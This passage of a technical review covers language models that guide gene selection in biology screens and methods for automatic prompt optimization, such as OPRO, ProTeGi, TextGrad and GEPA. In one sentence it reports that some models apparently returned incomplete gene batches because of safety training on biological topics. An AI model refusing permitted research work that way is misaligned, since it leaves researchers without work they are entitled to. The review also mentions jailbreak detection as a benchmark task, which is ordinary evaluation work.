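The prompt made this kind of learning easier. A program took up to four letters from the start of each hit's gene name and counted how often each prefix occurred. The prompt listed the five most common prefixes and included an instruction to look for genes with similar names. Ordinary code had therefore already done part of the search for a pattern in the results. Wainrib and colleagues write that "name-prefix-driven exploitation accounts for the performance gap" between the agents with and without results in the run described above.

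The shuffled-results test doesn't remove this problem, because shuffling the hits also changes the prefixes. The test shows that the whole system benefited from true results, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the program's. A simple rule that tested more genes with the most frequent prefixes might have produced much of the same gain. Including such a rule as a baseline would show how much the language model added.

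Some evidence suggests that the model can learn without the list of prefixes. The prompt for the version that reached 31.4 hits focused on similarities in the cells' appearance and included instructions not to rely on names alone. For one feature, the agent noticed that hits from several unrelated biological processes changed the texture of the nucleus in the same way, and inferred that they stopped cells from dividing. But this version also received ready-made summaries of the patterns among hits, as well as measurements that the simpler version lacked.

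The comparison with Bayesian optimization is weaker still. The Gaussian process found 19.5 hits, about as many as the language model found when it was shown no results. The Gaussian process measured the similarity of genes only by known interactions between their proteins, and Wainrib and colleagues call this baseline "deliberately conservative". Richer gene features could have narrowed the gap. The baselines also did not include Linear UCB, the strongest classical method in most of the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

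### Genes that weren't in the library

Wainrib and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two Claude models to invalid proposals. With results in the prompt, 45.3% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed were missing from the library, compared with 9.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the missing genes were real and came from sensible families. Although the prompt listed every untested gene, Sonnet 4.5's share of invalid proposals rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth.

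The software filled the empty places with random genes, so nearly half of Sonnet 4.5's campaign was random search. At the average hit rate for random choice, those 450 random tests would yield about 5 of its 21.8 hits. That leaves about 17 hits from 550 valid proposals, or 3.1%. The same rough calculation for Sonnet 4.6, which had 90 random tests, gives about 28 hits from 910 valid proposals, also 3.1%.

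Sonnet 4.5's total may therefore understate how much it learned from its results. The calculation somewhat favours Sonnet 4.5, because a model with fewer valid proposals may have used only its best ideas. Still, it casts doubt on the conclusion that models learn from results only above a certain level of ability. A program that rejected invalid genes and requested replacements would give a fairer comparison.

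Invalid proposals also don't fully explain why Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from feedback. Their datasets covered more than 18,000 of the roughly 19,000 human protein-coding genes, so a real gene would rarely have been missing. The newer model, the list of prefixes, the larger number of rounds and the structure of the data could all have contributed to the different result.

### Mixed results in smaller tests

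Two other studies from late 2026 found less clear benefits. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a method in which a language model maintains hypotheses that guide a Bayesian search. On a cell-culture task, the researchers shuffled the results used to update these hypotheses but left the surrogate's data intact. The final result was 0.0275 better with true results, with a 95% interval from −0.0232 to 0.0850. Average progress during the search was slightly better with shuffled results, again with an interval that included zero. Six pairs of runs were too few to determine whether true results helped, and the intact surrogate may have compensated for bad hypotheses.

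*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports tests on 36 biological assays in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a prediction procedure as new measurements arrived. The value of the model's changes depended on how far the test variants were from the existing data. On randomly drawn test variants, the procedure scored 0.590 under the model's full control and 0.603 without its edits, on a scale based on rank correlation. On variants with changes at positions missing from the training data, full control scored 0.060 higher than no edits.

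### More models and more experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, September 2026), a study at the biotechnology company Genentech. The team collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, experiments that use gene editing to change the activity of thousands of genes and measure the effects. They kept 20 recent screens for testing and let each method choose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The main score is the number of hits a method finds divided by the number expected from random choice.

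Edwards and colleagues ran five language models with and without the results of earlier rounds. In the runs without results, the prompt still listed the genes already tested. The other teams shuffled the results instead of removing them.

| Model | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
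| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.32 | 2.65 |

All five models scored higher with results, by a similar amount, but they kept 88% to 93% of their scores without results, so most of their success came from prior knowledge. Chan and Mora Jimenez likewise found that their language model used both prior knowledge and feedback for neural operators. The gains here are much smaller than Sonnet 4.6's gain in the Cell Painting study, perhaps partly because the prompts by Edwards and colleagues listed hits and non-hits without pointing out common prefixes.

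The choice of test screens favoured prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues included only screens where a Gemini model could already predict some hits from the description. On less familiar biology, the models would probably start with lower scores, and feedback might matter more or be harder to use.

This study also scores invalid proposals differently from the others. Invented gene names and empty places in a batch lower the score, but real genes that a screen didn't measure don't affect it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 often returned fewer than 100 genes, possibly because of their safety training on biological topics. Their scores therefore partly reflect incomplete batches rather than poor choices.

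To find out how much more a model could learn from the results, Edwards and colleagues trained a small transformer, AssayFormer, on 1,349 older screens. It represents each gene by ten numbers, initially calculated from the screens in which that gene was a hit. Given a description of a new screen and the results so far, it scores every untested gene. The last stage of training taught it to use feedback by rewarding it only for finding more hits than a version that wasn't given the results.

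AssayFormer gained substantially more from results than the language models did. In one example, its fourth batch contained 11 hits with access to earlier results and 7 without. But AssayFormer started with less knowledge about each screen, so its overall score of 4.83 was about the same as the 4.81 scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model in the study. The language models found many hits early and then slowed down, while AssayFormer kept improving.

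Edwards and colleagues therefore combined the two. In AssayLoop, a language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer chooses them for the remaining seven. With either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, AssayLoop scored 5.67 and found almost 28% of all hits after testing about 5% of the genes.

The earlier methods for gene selection did not do as well on these screens. LLMNN scored 2.39, and the hypothesis-tracking agent by Wainrib and colleagues scored 2.76. Both depend heavily on the language model and gene features they use, so we can't tell from these scores whether the underlying ideas are good. Two Bayesian methods that started each screen without data from earlier screens scored 2.59 and 2.41, well below the better language models.

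AssayFormer's advantage depends on a large archive of similar experiments, though they need not be of exactly the same kind. When Edwards and colleagues removed all training screens in the same broad category as the test screen, the score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59. Adding more training screens was still improving performance when the data ran out. A laboratory developing an entirely new type of experiment has no such archive, so it would have to combine a language model's first guesses with a method that learns from the new results alone.

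## How does a language model optimize prompts?

Testing a prompt produces a score and the written answers behind it, whereas a laboratory experiment usually produces only a measurement. A language model can read the answers to work out what went wrong. Some methods for optimizing prompts use only the scores. Others also use written criticism of wrong answers, and the most recent add a record of the steps that led to those answers.

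### An instruction as the candidate

In prompt optimization, a candidate is an instruction ρ for a language model, here called the task model. The objective is the task model's average score over questions Q with known answers A:

f(ρ) = average over (Q, A) of score(ρ, Q, A)

An optimizing model writes candidate prompts, and a model, which may be the same one, is tested on a task with each prompt. On many tasks, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) treated this as black-box optimization because people can't tell how well a model will follow an instruction without trying it.

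Similar instructions can have very different scores. Yang and colleagues tested instructions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the task model. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." Combining the two into "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." gave only 49.4%. A Gaussian process that gives similar predictions for instructions with similar meanings would predict these scores poorly.

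Each evaluation is also noisy, because it uses only a sample of questions. If an instruction's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an instruction's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that one instruction is better than another. Using more questions reduces the noise but requires more model calls. Yang and colleagues scored each instruction on about 260 GSM8K questions. At eight instructions per step, a full run of 200 steps takes about 416,000 calls to the task model.

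### Choosing by score alone

In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method from Zhou and colleagues, the optimizing model receives a few example inputs and outputs and writes instructions (50 by default) that could have produced the outputs. APE scores all the instructions on a small random sample of questions, drops the weakest, and scores the rest on further questions. It scores only the few that remain on the full training set, so it uses few evaluations on bad instructions.

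With OpenAI's InstructGPT, the chosen instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks in one collection, and about as well or better on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a larger and more varied collection. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the process, with the model paraphrasing the best instructions in each round. This improved the average candidate but barely changed the best one. APE is therefore close to random search with a very good source of candidates. It uses the scores to select instructions but doesn't include them in the model's input, so the model can't use them to write better ones.

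OPRO shows the model the scores. When optimizing prompts, it also includes three sample questions from the task in the meta-prompt. The table gives the test accuracy of each instruction on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L as the task model. OPRO found the last two instructions in the table.

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| (none) | 34.0% |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
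| Let's do the math! | 76.3% |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. The gains on GSM8K were much smaller with text-bison, where the best instruction reached 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for an instruction APE had found for another model. The GSM8K results are slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models.

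Seeing earlier instructions and their accuracies helped OPRO. When the optimizing model wrote 50 instructions at once without feedback, none beat the starting instruction on the GSM8K training questions. The iterative search found a better one, "Let's do the math!", after evaluating a similar number. Removing the accuracies from the meta-prompt while keeping the instructions in the same order also made the results worse. APE gained much less from iterating, perhaps because it only paraphrased its best instructions.

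### Populations of prompts

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, kept a population of prompts and had GPT-3.5 combine and change them. In the genetic version, a prompt with score sᵢ becomes a parent with probability

pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_N)

The model combines two parent prompts and mutates the result, and the software then keeps the N best of the old and new prompts. Prompts with higher scores are only slightly more likely to be chosen as parents. For example, a prompt that scores 75 is 7% more likely to be chosen than one that scores 70.

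The other version imitates differential evolution, a numerical method that makes a new point from three old ones:

y = a + F(b − c)

The model looks for the parts in which two prompts differ, because subtracting one sentence from another has no obvious meaning. If one prompt begins "Read the review carefully" and another "Read the review quickly", it changes only the last word and adds the new wording to the best prompt so far. It then combines the result with an existing prompt, and the new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. Changing only the differing parts preserves wording that several good prompts share. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 75.6% with this limit and 69.9% without it.

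On seven classification tasks with Alpaca, a small open model, the differential version averaged 77.1%, the genetic version 76.3%, APE 73.8% and human-written instructions 71.1%. On 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with GPT-3.5, the differential version scored an average of 3.5 points higher than the prompt "Let's think step by step."

EvoPrompt's optimizing model is given prompts but no sample questions, so it depends on starting prompts that already describe the task. When Yang and colleagues started from two generic sentences on GSM8K, both versions of EvoPrompt made the prompts worse, while OPRO improved them.

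### A worked revision

Other methods show the optimizing model the task model's mistakes. The following example is invented. A software company wants to sort messages from its customers, and starts with this instruction:

```
Label the message "urgent" or "not urgent".
```

The task model labels six messages and gets three wrong.

| Message | Model's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| PLEASE call me about the brochure!!! | urgent | not urgent |
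| The app hasn't opened since this morning. | not urgent | urgent |
| Add a dark theme or I'm cancelling. | urgent | not urgent |

The optimizing model reads the instruction and the three mistakes and writes a criticism:

```
The instruction does not define "urgent", so the labels follow the
customer's tone. The correct labels seem to depend on whether the
customer can use the product.
```

It then uses the criticism to revise the instruction:

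```
Label the message "urgent" if the customer cannot use the product
now. Otherwise label it "not urgent". Ignore tone, capital letters
and threats to cancel.
```

On the same six messages, the revision corrects all three mistakes but mislabels a complaint about a double charge, which the company counts as urgent. The score rises from 3 to 5 out of 6, so the revision goes on to a larger test. On 50 other messages, it corrects eight of the old instruction's mistakes and makes three new ones, which raises the score from 36 to 41. A method that accepts any improvement would keep the revision. If the score had fallen to 35, the method would have kept the old instruction, even if the criticism that led to the revision sounded sensible.

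The evidence that the revision is better is still modest. The two instructions give different results on 11 messages. If they were equally good, the new one would do better on at least eight of these about 11% of the time. A cautious company would test the new instruction on more messages before relying on it.

### Why text carries more information than a score

A score out of 6 has seven possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information. The model could score 3 whether it misunderstood the labels, cut its answers short or misspelled "urgent". Each mistake calls for a different revision, and the written answers show which one the model made. The software calculates the score from the answers and the correct labels, so the score adds no information to them.

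The optimizing model still has to interpret the text correctly. Yang and colleagues tried replacing OPRO's random sample questions with ones the task model got wrong, and the results were about the same. They concluded that the mistakes alone weren't informative enough for the models of 2023 to find what caused them. Methods based on written criticism have the model write a diagnosis before it revises the prompt.

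### Criticism as a search direction

ProTeGi, the method that Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, developed, repeats this kind of revision many times and keeps several prompts at once. In each of six steps:

1. The task model answers 64 training questions with a current prompt, and the software collects the mistakes in groups of four.
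2. For each group, the optimizing model writes four reasons why the prompt could have caused the mistakes.
3. For each reason, it writes a revised prompt, followed by two paraphrases of that revision.
4. The software draws eight of the new prompts at random for each current prompt, then tests them and keeps the best four overall.

To save model calls in the last step, ProTeGi treats each prompt as an arm of a slot machine whose payout is unknown. It spends the next evaluations on the prompt with the highest value of

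Q(p) + c√(log t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of questions it has been tested on, t is the current round and c is a constant. Like the upper confidence bound in Bayesian optimization, this favours prompts that have done well or that have had few tests. With an average of 25 evaluations per prompt, it led to a final score of 0.83 on detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of evaluations. The score here is F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are real jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks found.

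On four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat the starting prompts by an average of 15.3 points and APE's undirected paraphrasing by 3.9. The test sets had only 150 examples each. In a larger check with 12 repeats and a small budget, its lead over paraphrasing was five points of accuracy on the jailbreak task but only one or two on the others.

Some of the criticisms were misleading. For example, the task model missed a jailbreak that requested child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the revised prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming, which is a different task. Testing on other examples is needed to weed out revisions like this.

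*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2024) extended the idea to systems with several steps. A model first comments on how the final answer could be better. In a new request, TextGrad sends the model that comment and the prompt that produced the answer, and the model comments on how the prompt should change. In a longer system, comments pass backwards from step to step in the same way. For prompts, TextGrad accepts a revision only if it improves the score on validation questions.

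TextGrad optimized prompts for GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds of three questions each, with GPT-4o as the critic. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. Adding eight well-chosen worked examples to the original prompt instead gave the same accuracy as TextGrad on sorting words and GSM8K, but only 84.9% on counting objects.

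### Why a textual gradient is not a derivative

Pryzant and colleagues call such a criticism a "gradient", after the vector of derivatives that is used to train neural networks. For a differentiable loss L with parameters θ, a small step of size α against the gradient changes the loss as follows:

L(θ − α∇L) ≈ L(θ) − α‖∇L‖²

A small enough step always lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The chain rule also gives the exact effect of an early parameter on the final loss through any number of steps.

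Unlike a gradient, a written criticism of a prompt doesn't guarantee that a small enough change in the suggested direction will help. Sentences have no natural unit of distance, so there is no way to tell whether a revision is small enough, and following the advice may not help at all. When TextGrad passes comments backwards, a language model guesses each new comment from the last one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients as a metaphor for textual feedback.

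In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the metaphor by optimizing prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In one comparison, they replaced the chain of comments with a single request to rewrite the prompt after reading the results. The chain did significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when they accepted every revision without a validation test.

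In another comparison, Melcer and colleagues gave the optimizing model wrong answers labelled as correct. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks, whereas gradient descent with a false loss would normally lead to bad parameters. Like the permuted-feedback test on genes, this result suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on the content of the feedback. They think the revisions mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step, keeping to the format and not answering "unknown".

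The training questions still helped, since prompts revised with feedback beat prompts the model had improved without seeing any questions, on both the logic puzzles and the arithmetic. The study was large enough to detect big losses from wrong labels but could have missed small ones. Habits like these help on many tasks, but the model can learn a rule like the company's definition of "urgent" only from correct labels.

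### Letting a Bayesian optimizer choose

Many applications make several calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. One call might write a search query, for instance, and another might answer the question from the documents found. If the final answer is wrong, the score doesn't show which prompt was at fault. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, addressed this with a hybrid method, MIPRO. It works in three stages:

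1. The software runs the whole program on training questions and keeps the runs that score well. The inputs and outputs of each call in those runs become worked examples for that call's prompt.
2. A language model reads a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the worked examples, then writes several instructions for each call.
3. TPE, the classical tuning method, searches for the best combination of instructions and sets of examples.

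Two calls, each with ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of examples, give 10,000 combinations. TPE tests some of these, each on a small batch of questions, and learns which choices tend to go with high scores. The combination with the best average score is periodically tested on the full training set.

The table gives test scores with Llama 3 8B on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from two articles, and on a version with extra rules for the format of the answer.

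| What the method optimizes | HotPotQA | With format rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Worked examples | 45.8 | 10.4 |
| Both (MIPRO) | 46.4 | 23.3 |

Examples helped much more than instructions on the ordinary questions, but a few examples couldn't convey all the format rules. MIPRO was the best method on five of seven tasks.

The Bayesian search contributed less than the candidates themselves. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues optimized only the examples, TPE scored 77.4 on a logic task and random search scored 75.4. On HotPotQA and a fact-checking task, TPE led by 0.4 points, which was not significant. MIPRO also writes all its instructions before the search begins, so it can use later results only to choose among them, not to write better ones.

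### GEPA, step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines written criticism with a population of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, who include several of MIPRO's developers, designed it for programs with one or more prompts (*GEPA*, 2025). They count how many rollouts it uses, where a rollout is one run of the program on one task, including scoring.

GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set, for finding faults, and a Pareto set, for comparing candidates. It scores the starting program on every task in the Pareto set, then repeats these steps:

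1. Select a parent from the candidates so far, by a rule explained below.
2. Select one of the parent's prompts to revise, taking each in turn.
3. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and record what happened, including the model's reasoning, its calls to tools and their results.
4. Give a language model the current prompt, this record, the scores and any written feedback from the scoring program. The model diagnoses the faults and writes a new prompt.
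5. Run the revised program on the same batch. If its average score isn't higher than the parent's, discard it.
6. Otherwise, add it to the candidates and score it on the whole Pareto set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto set.

The feedback in step 4 can be much more specific than a score. If a program fails to compile, its score is 0, but the compiler's message may show which line is faulty. In the HotPotQA program, the starting prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA's version includes advice such as looking for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first search found a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

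The rule for selecting parents keeps the search from following only one lineage of prompts. In this invented example, three candidates have scores on four tasks.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.625 |

A has the best score on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA selects A as the parent with 75% probability and B with 25%. It never selects C, even though C's average is higher than B's, because A is better than C on every task. B contains something that works on task 3, and a revision might keep that strength while fixing B's weaknesses. GEPA also removes a candidate that ties for the best score on some tasks if other candidates make it redundant.

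On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts when it used this rule to choose which prompts to revise. Always revising the best prompt raised the score by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1. About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depended on this choice.

The batch test in step 5 takes little compute but is unreliable. Suppose a batch has three tasks, the parent solves half of all tasks, and the revision is no better. If their results are independent, the revision still scores higher on the batch 34% of the time. Scores on the larger Pareto set must then filter out these lucky candidates. This filter can also fail, since a mediocre prompt stays available as a parent if it happens to be the only one to solve a hard task.

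### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPRO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each question and changes the model's weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. It learns only from the scores. The table shows test scores with Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

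| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
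| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.8 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost on AIME-2025. The claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, out of a budget of 3,593. On average, GEPA's budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates on the Pareto set, and only 79 to 737 per task to produce the feedback behind its best prompts.

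These results show that revising prompts can work better than training weights when only a few thousand rollouts are available. The advantage may not hold with many more rollouts, because GRPO might have continued to improve. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects often train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights outsiders can't train with GRPO in this way. TextGrad reached 59.1 and MIPROv2 58.7. The lead over MIPROv2 averaged about seven points with either model. GEPA rewrote only the instructions, although worked examples had been the more valuable part of the prompt for MIPRO. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the success of instructions alone to newer models, which follow detailed instructions better and are better at analysing their own mistakes.

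An optional step, Merge, builds a new candidate by taking different prompts from two successful lines of revision. It raised the average to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B, so it isn't a safe default.

### Methods of 2026

GEPA has become a standard baseline, and it still gives large gains with some newer models. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt improved by hand gained two points, which was not significant. GEPA also beat SkillOpt, another automatic optimizer. Part of GEPA's gain came from specifying the expected form of the answer, such as an exact value instead of a decimal. The average response time fell from 66 to 46 seconds. These results come from a single optimization run, and another run might have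 found a better or worse prompt.

MIPROv2 sometimes beats GEPA. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compares them on prompts that leave out important details of the task, and MIPROv2 was more accurate in five of eight comparisons. In one, the original prompt scored 24.8%, GEPA's 42.6% and MIPROv2's 45.5%. One possible reason is that MIPROv2 adds worked examples, which can convey a missing detail that nobody has put into words.

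Several newer methods each change one part of the process. SAPO, from *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), revises separate segments of a prompt instead of rewriting all of it, which should make it easier to fix one fault without disturbing the parts that work. It had the best average score of the optimizers tested in that paper. *STEVE* (2026) adds stricter checks to revisions based on textual gradients. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) aims to reduce the resources used for validation, which takes up most of GEPA's budget, and *AdaGEPA* (2026) adapts how GEPA allocates feedback. These methods have been tested on different tasks and models, so their results don't show which is strongest.

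General coding agents can also run the procedure without special software. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes GEPA's steps in an ordinary written request. Claude Opus 4.7 then carries them out and stores each prompt and its scores in files.

Other work combines prompt optimization with training. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for other models, so that a new task doesn't need its own long search. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses GEPA to adapt a model's prompts while slower training adapts its weights. *P^2O* (2026) also alternates between optimizing prompts and training weights, and found that the prompts that solve the most problems aren't always the best for training. With GEPA's prompts, the model solved an average of 24.4% of a set of hard problems when a stronger model was the critic, and 16.2% when it was its own critic.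 That advantage did not carry over to the trained model, apparently because it couldn't absorb the behaviour that the stronger critic's prompts brought out.

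## Do optimized prompts keep their gains?

A prompt optimizer compares many prompts on a limited set of questions and returns the one with the highest score. That score usually reflects luck as well as quality, so it overstates how well the prompt will do on new questions. The gain can also shrink or vanish when someone repeats the search or gives the prompt to another model.

### Why the best score is too high

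Suppose an optimizer tests 100 prompts, each on 50 questions. All 100 have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The chance that any particular prompt gets at least 46 questions right is only 1.85%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0185)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85

On average, the highest-scoring prompt gets 46.4 of its 50 questions right, or about 93%. The search seems to have gained 13 points, even though all the prompts are equally good. With 500 questions per prompt, the highest-scoring one would score about 84%.

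Testing the winning prompt on a held-out test set, whose questions played no part in the search, reveals the error. The prompt's expected accuracy on these new questions is 80% again, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. Scoring all 100 prompts on the test set and reporting the best would bring the bias back, and showing the optimizer test questions would be worse. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimizer received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

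In practice, the prompts in a search are usually tested on the same questions and share much of their wording, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller than in this example. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated the bias from existing test results. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the test questions, adjusted the scores so that no prompt was better than the original on average, and recorded the largest gain that remained.

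Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. On a task of detecting toxic comments, grouped by the identities they mentioned, the best of 36 prompts raised this accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that luck alone would produce on average. On a task of spotting contradictions, the best gain was 3.8 points, against 1.4 from luck, so it was probably real. Worst-group accuracy is especially noisy because each group contains only part of the test set. Luck produced about three times as large a gain on it as on overall accuracy.

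### Gains on unseen tasks

Several recent studies tested optimized prompts on held-out data and found that gains often shrink but don't disappear. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to revise the two prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions. GEPA selected the best version on 24 validation tasks, and the researchers then tested it on 500 tasks about other topics. The reward ranged from 0 to 1. Wrong answers received 0, and the reward for other answers depended mainly on how well the citations supported the report's claims.

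| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The test gain was clearly above zero in all three runs, but it was only 39% to 76% of the validation gain. Choosing among candidates on just 24 tasks with a noisy judge is enough to explain much of that gap.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) compared six optimizers on eight models, with three runs each. The optimizers trained on 559 chess puzzles, and the resulting prompts were tested on another 559. Of 47 combinations of model and optimizer, 14 did significantly better than the starting prompt, when about two would be expected by chance. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, whose accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.9%. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and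 GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't improve significantly with any optimizer, and one optimizer lowered Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

The starting prompt was a single sentence, which left plenty of room for improvement. Three of the models that improved on puzzles also played short games against the chess engine Stockfish, but their moves were, on average, not significantly better than with the original prompt.

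Gains are less likely to hold when the new questions differ in kind from those used for optimization. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimized prompts on one set of maths problems and tested them on two others. TextGrad's prompts did worse than a fixed step-by-step prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons and better in seven. The four test models were small and dated from 2024. TextGrad had optimized the prompts for a different model, so the change of model may explain part of the loss.

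### Does the optimizer find the cause of the mistakes?

A revised prompt should carry over better if it fixes the real cause of the errors. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that models could identify that cause. GPT-4 wrote criticisms and revised prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on four tasks. In one experiment with Llama 2, the researchers flipped the model's answers to create fake mistakes for GPT-4 to criticize. The prompt search did about as well as with real mistakes on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

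From the second step on, more than half of GPT-4's criticisms of a prompt also matched earlier ones. On a counting task, a frequent criticism was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, sometimes even when the prompt already covered this. Paraphrasing the prompt without analyzing mistakes gave comparable results on many tasks.

Some of the criticism was useful, though. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased prompts that had been through one or two rounds of criticism, the best results usually beat those from paraphrasing the original prompts. GPT-4 had added helpful content, but its first wording often didn't suit the model being prompted.

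Evidence from newer models is mixed. In the 2025 experiment by Melcer and colleagues, wrong labels did little harm to prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits the older findings. But Lumer and colleagues found that the content of the feedback mattered. On 120 test tasks, the revised prompts gained an average of 0.075 when GPT-5.5 received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but lost 0.021 when it received only an overall score. Each average covers just two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result shows that detailed feedback led to better revisions, not that every diagnosis was correct.

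### Would a simpler method do as well?

In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang and colleagues compared OPRO with the plain instruction "Let's think step by step" on the GSM8K maths problems. Each model both wrote OPRO's instructions and answered the questions.

| Model | Plain instruction | Plain instruction and two worked examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
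| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

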